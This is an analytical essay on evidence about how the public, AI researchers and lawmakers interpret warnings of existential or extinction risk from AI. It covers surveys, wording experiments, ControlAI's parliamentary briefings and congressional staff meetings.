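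The label "aware" is slightly misleading, because the surveys measure how readily people think of AI when they think about extinction. They count a person who writes "robots" after watching a film as aware, but not a person who has read a great deal about AI risk and thinks nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids are all more likely to cause human extinction. The question doesn't include the word "existential", so the answers can't show how people understand the word.

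Trippenbach and colleagues instead measure public interest by Google searches, and their results are less encouraging for campaigners. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, then grew unevenly from a very low base. The two measures can both be accurate, since people can hear about a risk and remember it without searching for it.

Listing AI as one of the possible answers raises the number of people who choose it. In the British survey by Rethink Priorities, people had to come up with their own likely causes of extinction, and 9% named AI. When the pollster YouGov gave people a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, about 17% chose AI or robots. Rethink Priorities points out that YouGov's figure should if anything have been lower, because most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two causes, while nearly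 everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey gave three. Climate change did fall, from 58% with the open question to 38% with the list.

Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons why AI, by contrast, came up more often when people chose from a list than when they wrote their own answer. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but feel silly naming it until they see it listed as an acceptable answer. The second reason could matter to people who brief lawmakers, since a politician has more to lose by looking silly than an anonymous survey respondent.

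When a question asks for a probability, the answers depend even more on its format. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey paper discussed below, cites an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million. People who saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

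Most people have no settled estimate of the chance of extinction, and they seem to pick a number that looks reasonable on the scale they are given. A poll median of 15% is therefore weak evidence that the typical American believes the risk is 15%.

### Giving people the warning first

An experiment can measure a warning's effect more directly, by showing it to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. They tested the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

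Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

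The existential headlines had a modest effect. Compared with the control group, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another, while Hoes and Gilardi compared them with no message. Existential risk can therefore come last in a MaxDiff ranking even though warnings about it change some people's minds.

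The evidence that existential headlines don't distract people from immediate harms is reasonable but less conclusive than the paper's title implies. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a small, statistically insignificant change in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

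The researchers also noticed a problem with their own "capability" question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. A person could think that AI will be capable of killing everyone but won't do it. They also worried that the question mixed up how likely people thought a harm was with how bad they thought it would be, so in the later experiments they asked about likelihood and impact separately.

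*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a much longer warning, given at the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper.

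About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose from seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The average, which the paper calculates from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the size of that move mostly reflects the width of the ranges.

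Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it, but two people are too few to show a pattern. The survey can't show whether the newcomers learned for the first time what the risk was supposed to be, or already understood it and found Soares persuasive. It also had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

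The survey also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and 93% did before the talk. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. The wording was identical, so the gap of more than 50 points must come from differences in the audience, the date and the setting. When two polls differ in both wording and sample, a reader could easily mistake a difference between the people surveyed for an effect of the wording.

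### Rating likelihood and impact separately

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed about 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). The experts had all published at one of three leading machine learning conferences. The survey asked about each risk's probability and severity separately, because a single question about how worrying a risk is leaves it unclear which of the two people are thinking of.

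The survey described 18 scenarios, from job losses to human extinction. For each, people used sliders to rate how likely it was in the next decade or two and how much impact it would have, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Overall, voters rated the scenarios as more likely and higher in impact than experts did. But both groups considered the existential scenarios much less likely and much more severe than the others.

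This pattern looks more like disbelief than misreading. People who thought "existential" meant "very serious" might well have rated such a risk as quite likely, since very serious things happen often. But the respondents were judging plain descriptions, such as "human extinction", so their answers don't show how they would have understood "existential".

The three existential scenarios were dystopia, civilisational collapse and extinction, which are close to Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe. But specialists wouldn't necessarily call the first two existential as described, because the descriptions leave out whether the harm is permanent. In the dystopia question, AI takes over the world's governments and rules in a way most people find unacceptable, with no indication of whether humanity ever gets free. The collapse question describes mass famine and global anarchy, but not whether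 anyone rebuilds.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones, but their participants rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This result is hard to interpret because the two studies used different scenarios and scales, and a 1-to-10 scale leaves little room to rate anything above a harm that already scores 8. Some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants may also have shared the view, which Schubert and colleagues found to be common, that extinction is very bad but not uniquely so.

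Both studies have limits as guides to public opinion. The voters in the first were a fairly small online sample, and only 120 of the 8,000 experts the researchers emailed took part, so those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. The fieldwork is also old by the standards of AI, and Otto's figures suggest that more people now connect AI with extinction than did in 2023.

### Wording effects among AI researchers

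AI researchers presumably understand the vocabulary better than most people, but wording still affects their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The best-known question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts also wrote two variants of this question and showed each respondent at most one version.

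| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the second question was twice as high as the median answer to the first, even though the second outcome can't be more probable. If humans can't control an advanced AI system and it kills everyone, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the second question covers only some of the outcomes in the first. The medians were also 5% and 10% when AI Impacts asked the two questions in 2022, and the difference between the 2023 averages is larger than chance would easily produce. A likely explanation is that mentioning loss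 of control gave people a specific story to imagine, which made extinction seem more plausible.

Another question in the survey asked people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, they gave 9% to effects that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is well below the averages in the table, although the median was again 5%. People may have given extinction a lower percentage because they also had to assign percentages to good outcomes.

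One change in wording made almost no difference to people's answers. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some people a definition with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. That example might be expected to appeal to people who dislike talk of existential risk.

The main question matches the specialist definition of existential risk fairly well, because it includes permanent outcomes in which people survive. But the answers combine two very different events. A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, or almost no chance of that and a 5% chance that humans survive but permanently lose power to AI. A headline that reports this answer as a 5% chance of extinction changes what the researcher said.

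Kestin and Soares later adapted the question for the Harvard survey. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies face little outside interference, which could easily raise the estimates. Kauk (2026) put the question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts questions after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and focus on how much we should worry. He also objects that some questions required researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers expect. The second objection applies to the question about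 long-run effects but not to the three in the table. His broader objection applies to all of them, because a question that mentions only extinction and disempowerment may make these outcomes seem more worth considering.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in the survey, complaining that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how that would happen. His criticism of the question's clarity is fair, but more detail might not lower the estimates, since the version that mentioned loss of control produced higher ones. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

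For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected 4,260 survey responses in June and July 2024, about 3,700 of which included an answer to this question. They sorted the answers by hand, assigning up to three categories to each. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, below the worry that the public misunderstands AI (5.4%).

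O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk as a corrective to the focus on extinction, and criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. But the two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could believe there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, the spread of false information also came first, with 86% of respondents considering it a substantial or extreme concern.

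The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided the categories. They counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk but put a worry about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category, although AI Impacts would have counted it as existential risk if it was permanent and severe enough. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Existential risk, disempowerment, and "alignment and control" together total at most 8.4%. Not all of these people were thinking of a permanent catastrophe, so the figure under the specialist definition is probably between 3.4% and 8.4%.

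Both surveys had low response rates, 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for the London team, so the respondents to either could be unrepresentative. An invitation from an organisation known for its interest in existential risk might put off people like Dietterich. O'Donovan and colleagues also warn that their respondents will have understood terms differently. For example, 51% agreed that "artificial general intelligence" is inevitable, but the researchers had not defined the term.

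Experts' answers can sound far more alarming when the threshold for "catastrophe" is lower. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The study's examples of such outcomes are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single hurricane can cause. A lawmaker who heard only that experts gave 18 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe might imagine something closer to the end of the world.

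### Polls that change only the risk term

Searches turned up no poll, from 2026 or earlier, that replaces "existential risk" with "extinction risk" or another term and keeps everything else the same. The three AI Impacts variants come closest, but they all contain the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment and differ only in the cause or the time limit.

In a fairly simple poll, the pollster could ask a random third of the sample how likely AI is to cause "human extinction" this century, and another third how likely it is to cause "an existential catastrophe". The second group should give somewhat higher estimates even if everyone understands the term, because an existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and dystopia. A gap between the two groups would therefore be hard to interpret.

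The last third of respondents would also see the question about "an existential catastrophe", but with the specialist definition printed beside it. If people who saw only the term gave much higher estimates than people who saw the definition, the most likely explanation would be that many in the first group had a milder event in mind. Similar estimates would suggest that misreading is less common, although mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out.

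If about half of each group thought the event likely, the pollster would need roughly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Each group would then be larger than the whole sample in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. It would also be worth asking a few hundred respondents to explain the term in their own words, since even a clear gap between the groups wouldn't show what people had imagined instead.

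## Reports from people who brief lawmakers

Most people in the polls and message tests were members of the public or AI researchers. Much of the published evidence on how lawmakers react to warnings about AI comes from advocates who brief them and then write about the meetings. These advocates usually led the meetings they describe and wanted them to succeed, and outsiders can't check what anyone said.

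The most detailed reports come from ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with over 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

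### How ControlAI briefs a parliamentarian

Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI first designs policies to stop the development of superintelligence, then informs everyone relevant in the democratic process and tries to convince them to take a stance. Its briefings of lawmakers are part of the second step.

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Cold emails worked better than expected, as long as someone followed up with those who didn't reply. Many of the parliamentarians who accepted a briefing valued it. Briefings lasted 45 minutes, and two members of ControlAI's team usually led them.

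The briefers show the 2023 expert statement on extinction before making any argument. If a campaigner says that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker will probably ask "How so?", and the campaigner has little authority to answer. So the briefer reports what Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said, hands over the list of signatories and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. Lawmakers read down the list, and some remark on a name they recognise, such as Bill Gates.

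The briefer then explains why these people are worried. García Martínez recommends the phrase "grown, not built". Engineers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software, and even experts understand little of how the result works. This explanation prepares the listener for the idea of loss of control. The briefer may also compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which companies have to show are safe before the public uses them.

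Some lawmakers object that company heads exaggerate the power of AI in order to attract investment. These lawmakers understand the claim but doubt it. García Martínez responds that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares so that they could speak about them too.

Briefers try to replace jargon with plain explanations. García Martínez lists "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" as examples of words likely to confuse people. "Existential" isn't among the examples, and it isn't needed in the recommended pitch because the word used in the expert statement is "extinction". ControlAI's results are therefore poor evidence of how lawmakers understand "existential".

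At the end, the briefers ask the lawmaker to support a public statement. It has three parts:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services, but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The UK can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

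### What the signatures show

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the record to February 2026. lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, give a later count.

| Date | Briefings | Supporters of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 parliamentarians, plus 8 meetings with staff only | 1 in 3 of the lawmakers briefed |
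| February 2026 | 140 first briefings, 14 of them with staff only | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |

When ControlAI first showed the text to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed it. The prediction was wrong, which suggests that people who work in Parliament can misjudge what their colleagues will sign.

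But this success doesn't show that "extinction" is the best word, because ControlAI seems to have kept the same wording throughout. García Martínez says it would take a great deal of evidence to change a message the group cares deeply about. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it means we can't tell whether a statement about "existential" or "catastrophic" risk would have attracted more signatures or fewer.

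It is also unclear how much the signatures reveal about understanding, because anyone can verify that a lawmaker signed, but not why. García Martínez, however, calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay by the person who devised ControlAI's plan, similarly treats public support for a campaign as evidence that politicians have been informed.

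The statement is easier to sign than these descriptions imply. Its first sentence says only that experts have given a warning, which is true whether or not the experts are right. An MP who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could sign because the government promised regulation and hasn't delivered it. Another might sign mainly out of concern for national security.

Some advocates want more than a signature from policymakers. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments will pass strong enough laws only if policymakers "actually get it", by which it means they understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans will kill everyone. This standard requires belief as well as comprehension, so a minister who could explain MIRI's argument but thought it was wrong would not meet it.

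Even as a measure of willingness to sign, the figure of one in three is imprecise. If the 70 parliamentarians were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be:

0.33 ± 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 70) = 0.33 ± 0.11

The true share could then easily be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. This range accounts only for chance. The 70 had agreed to a meeting about AI, many of them after an email from a stranger, so they were probably more open to the subject than colleagues who never replied. García Martínez doesn't say how many people ControlAI contacted, so it is hard to estimate how much this affects the share.

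The share of politicians who signed after a meeting later rose. According to lgonza and the co-author, about 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed. This figure seems to include the early meetings, so the rate in the later ones was probably above half.

The briefers may have become better at explaining extinction risk, but García Martínez also describes a social effect. The first supporters took the greatest political risk. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, and other MPs found it easier to get involved when they saw people they trusted on the list. A lawmaker who signs for this reason may not understand the warning any better than one who refused a year earlier.

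Some supporters signed by email or before their meeting started. If the 48.5% is based on about 160 meetings, it accounts for roughly 78 of the 125 signatures. ControlAI would then have had little chance to explore what the other 47 or so signatories understood before they signed. They may have learned about the issue elsewhere, such as from a colleague or a newspaper.

A sceptical commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* tried to find out what the signatures meant. By February 2026, ControlAI had 112 supporters, and the commenter counted 35 MPs among them. The commenter picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the search found nothing or only remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or the effect of data centres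 on the climate.

This is a sensible check, but five people are far too few. One in five is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 72%. Silence is also hard to interpret, since an MP may understand a risk but be busy with other issues, such as hospital closures.

The commenter also cited a parliamentary motion on the dangers of AI chatbots, which 33 MPs had signed, as evidence that it isn't very hard to get 35 MPs to sign something critical of AI. This is partly fair, but the motion was about harms that MPs already hear about from constituents, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. The ControlAI statement mentions extinction, which insiders had expected to put everyone off.

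Another commenter distinguished "fake" political acts, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. On this view, informing lawmakers may be enough to get their signatures, but passing a law requires persuading them. "Fake" is too harsh, as supporters have since raised the subject in two House of Lords debates and proposed an amendment to a bill. But the distinction is useful, because lawmakers have more reason to question what "extinction" means before voting for something expensive.

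### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table shows the four most useful cases. The last two columns are worked out from their figures, and "staff" means people working directly on Parliament.

| Campaign | Parliamentarians signed | Time | Staff | Signed per year | Signed per year per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
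| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited quickly for a small group that worked on an unfamiliar issue and started with no contacts in Parliament. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had political insiders among its leaders and a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch. The Big Ask campaigned on climate change, which was already a well-known problem when the campaign began.

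The claim that direct briefings are more efficient than the other methods is weaker. lgonza and the co-author say the briefings produced more signatures per staff member than Zero Hour's approach, but the table shows that this depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament.

The rate also depends on the start date. They count from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support in September. Counting from September gives about 75 signatures a year, fewer than the People's Pledge gathered.

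The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask wanted MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment, while Zero Hour asked them to back a specific bill. ControlAI's statement is probably in between, because it uses an alarming word but leaves the content of the regulation open.

lgonza and the co-author openly acknowledge a conflict of interest. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The comparison ends by recommending more funding for ControlAI. None of this makes the figures wrong, and the comparison was partly a hard test because all eight of the other campaigns were well known and relatively successful. But it measures how fast campaigns recruited supporters. A campaign with a widely misunderstood slogan could do just as well.

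### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses an earlier series of briefings in Washington, the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Akash was working at the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its statement on extinction.

Like ControlAI, Akash emailed people without an introduction and was surprised by how many replied. Akash's meetings were less scripted than ControlAI's. Akash usually began by asking whether the staffer had questions about AI. Most staffers wanted Akash to start, so Akash described the center's work on "global security risks from advanced AI" and some ideas for regulation, then paused for questions. Akash also mentioned the extinction statement once it was public.

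Some staffers responded by asking more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without losing to China. The deepfake questions are very weak evidence of misreading, because Akash had invited questions about anything to do with AI, and busy staffers asked what they needed to know.

Akash and hath give some evidence that staff understood the scale of the warning. Many people found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, although Akash had expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some said they were worried about "SkyNet-like AIs", after the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. People who make that comparison probably understand that the warning is about more than an ordinary serious problem.

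Staff often seemed genuinely concerned about extinction but had no plans to work on it, and were glad that someone else was thinking about it. Akash found this a useful reminder that few people go straight from "this is an existential risk" to "I should consider working on it". That step is typical of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

This looks like staffers believing in the risk but not acting on it, and there are ordinary reasons for that. Akash estimates that a staffer has about a hundred priorities, and most of the staffers Akash met were fairly junior. But a staffer who saw extinction as one large problem among many might also have expressed concern and done nothing. Akash's account can't rule this out for any particular staffer.

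Akash and García Martínez warn that their listeners were polite. Congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, and British parliamentarians don't tell guests that a meeting was a waste of time. Both briefers therefore paid more attention to what people did afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or sharing a draft. This is a good way to tell interest from courtesy, but it doesn't show whether a lawmaker understood the risk.

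Akash's results look modest by this stricter standard. Akash and hath report about four staffers (6–8% of the meetings) who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation. Roughly 10% of offices were interested in introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's bill. These figures can't be compared directly with ControlAI's one in three, because a signature takes much less effort than working on a bill.

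Akash also rarely emphasised loss of control or superintelligence. They were part of a longer list of dangers, and Akash would give them more weight another time. If a staffer left one of these meetings with only a vague idea of how AI could cause extinction, that may have been due more to the pitch than to the vocabulary.

### Misunderstandings that briefers noticed

Searches found no first-hand report of a lawmaker or official who took "existential" to mean "very big". A useful report would include who noticed the mistake, how they noticed it, and in roughly how many meetings.

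The closest thing to such a report is some advocates' impression, shared online, that American policymakers see little difference between an AI that causes a national security crisis and one that kills everyone. The advocates don't quote an official or say how many meetings their impression is based on. Policymakers may also know exactly what each phrase means but think both risks call for the same response.

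Briefers have reported many other misunderstandings. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the first 70 parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools such as ChatGPT for basic tasks like drafting a speech. This estimate seems to be based on conversations rather than a questionnaire. A staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that the recipes weren't very good. Anyone with that experience of AI might find a warning about extinction absurd.

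In the later report, García Martínez quotes three American examples from an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. The table lists them with two British examples.

| What people believed or didn't know | Who | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| They didn't know that whistleblower laws leave out AI developers | At least five congressional offices, December 2024 | They were very surprised to hear it |
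| They didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works | One member of the House of Representatives, February 2025 | Not explained |
| They needed help explaining what a data centre is | The director of one district office, April 2025 | The director asked for written material |
| They believed that if an AI system misbehaves, an engineer must have programmed it to | An unstated number of UK parliamentarians | Confusion when the briefer described loss of control |
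| They believed that a company's board would stop a dangerous AI system | One UK parliamentarian | The parliamentarian said so |

None of these is a misreading of a risk term. The question about data centres comes closest, but the director may have known the answer and wanted help explaining it to constituents. The remark about company boards expresses a belief about how businesses behave.

The idea that an engineer must have programmed the behaviour matters most for understanding loss of control, because a person who believes it may take "loss of control" to mean a programming error that the company can fix. García Martínez, posting as leticiagarcia, mentioned this idea in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong. García Martínez also describes a related misconception, that an AI system has to be conscious or evil to scheme against people.

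*Best practices already exist* complains that some government officials in charge of AI don't know what a "jailbreak" is (a way of getting an AI system to ignore its safety rules), but it doesn't say which country they work for or how many there are.

The lack of reports that lawmakers misunderstand "existential" is only weak evidence that they understand it. Briefers noticed most of the misunderstandings in the table because someone asked a question, looked surprised or stated a belief. People are less likely to ask about a familiar word, as with "adaptation" in the climate interviews, so a lawmaker who misread "existential" would have had little reason to interrupt. Briefers who always say "extinction" would rarely encounter this misunderstanding.

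Advocates' written material for lawmakers could help, but it doesn't always define the most important terms. Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a one-page introduction for new members of Congress and their staff, explains "fine tuning" and "model weights" but doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". It describes loss of control as a superintelligent system acting unpredictably or against human intentions, "potentially causing harm", which a reader could easily take to mean something much milder than the end of humanity. The four-page handout in Torres's *Congressional Briefing Printouts* does include the 2023 statement on extinction.

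Advocates may also encourage a milder reading when they adapt their message to the listener. PauseAI's *US Lobby Guide* advises volunteers to connect the issue with each legislator's priorities and committee work. This could help a legislator see why AI matters, but a member of an agriculture committee who hears mainly about AI and farming may remember the farming rather than the existential risk. García Martínez recommends giving every party the same message, mostly for the sake of honesty. This also makes it less likely that lawmakers respond differently because they heard different things.

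### Lawmakers' own words in public

The briefers' accounts are the only record outsiders have of what lawmakers said in these private meetings. Lawmakers sometimes give their own version of the warning in public hearings and interviews, which are easier to check.

In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X*, a senator describes the public's fear of a device that is "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating" and might create dangerous viruses. The senator then says the witnesses have given fact-based views of the dangers, including "potentially even human extinction". These remarks are good evidence of understanding, although the senator had read the witnesses' testimony and may have borrowed some of its language.

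*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a less sympathetic version from Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI and said that AI's possible harms "do not include an army of evil robots" taking over the world. If Obernolte thinks that is the warning, he has partly misread it, because researchers worried about loss of control don't assume that AI will be evil or have an army of robots. But he may just be mocking a claim he understands and rejects. A follow-up question would have helped to clarify which he meant.

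*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that at a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, a witness who founded a technology think tank, evidently took "destruction" literally and replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us."

According to the same article, the discussion "took a turn toward the existential" as lawmakers aired their worries, which included federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots and people using AI to make pornographic images of others. A reader who saw only the sentence with that phrase would have a poor idea of how many lawmakers had talked about survival.

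### Getting better evidence from the same meetings

Briefers could test lawmakers' understanding in their existing meetings with very little extra effort. A briefer could say that some scientists think AI poses an existential risk, and ask what the lawmaker takes that to mean. The briefer would need to ask this before showing the expert statement, because the statement mentions extinction and would reveal the answer.

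Before requesting a signature, the briefer could ask again, "If a colleague asked you what these scientists are warning about, what would you say?" García Martínez already wants lawmakers to be able to answer such questions in their own words, since people will ask why they support the campaign. A short call a month later would show what they remembered, whereas in the meeting they might repeat a phrase they had just heard, as some people may have done in the German climate experiment.

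Two ControlAI staff usually attend, so one could write down the answers word for word. Someone who wasn't at the meeting and doesn't know whether the lawmaker signed could then sort the answers, mainly by whether they describe extinction, another permanent catastrophe, or a disaster from which humanity would recover.

Even a few dozen answers would be useful. If 30 lawmakers explained "existential risk" and none gave the milder meaning, the true rate of that mistake among lawmakers who accept such meetings would probably be below 10%. If six got it wrong, the rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, which is a wide range but enough to show that the problem is real.

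Briefers could also toss a coin before each meeting to decide whether the first question says "existential risk" or "extinction risk", then compare how well people understand each term. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, which leaves room for this test. With 140 meetings, 70 for each term, it would reliably detect only a large difference in understanding, of roughly 20 to 25 percentage points. Several groups could pool their results if they asked the same question. They would also need to record how many people they invited and how many declined, so that readers could judge how unusual the attendees were.

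The main practical objection is that politicians may not like a lobbyist quizzing them. A briefer could avoid this by asking for advice, such as how the lawmaker would explain the warning to constituents. García Martínez found that parliamentarians welcomed a setting where they could ask "silly questions", so many would probably not mind answering a simple question themselves.

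## Interviews and controlled experiments with officials and legislators

Lawmakers may not be fully frank with a campaigner who is about to ask for their signature. Academic researchers usually have less at stake, and they have studied policymakers in two main ways. Some have interviewed officials at length about how they discuss catastrophic risk. Others have run field experiments, randomly giving legislators different information during their ordinary work and recording what the legislators do next.

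These studies are better designed than advocates' records of their briefings. But the experiments mostly measured interest or support rather than understanding, and the clearest test of legislators' understanding was a question about a coin toss.

### What officials say about risk words

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams of the University of Warwick interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. They covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current policy deals with those dangers, and the obstacles to better policy.

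Nathan and Hyams first approached trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then asked interviewees to suggest others. This gave them access to some very senior policymakers, but people who recommend each other may think alike. Not all interviewees worked directly on catastrophic threats.

The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with codes, revised the codes as they read, and grouped them into themes. For example, they put the codes "GCR brand" (GCR is short for global catastrophic risk) and "policy concepts" under "language", which became part of a theme called "influence", about how individual policymakers can make a difference. This method is good at finding ideas the researchers hadn't expected, but it can't show how common an idea is. Nathan and Hyams say they did not aim to make claims about policymakers in general.

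They also use "global catastrophic risk" broadly, for hazards that are "ruinous, or terminal, to the whole of humanity". So interviewees who discuss the term may be thinking of extinction as well as disasters that humanity would survive.

One interviewee, who had tried to interest decision-makers in the dangers of artificial general intelligence, said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that people who work on risk mitigation would see it as "too far out". The interviewee thought "tail end risk mitigation", meaning the mitigation of unlikely, extreme outcomes, might fit existing policy concepts better.

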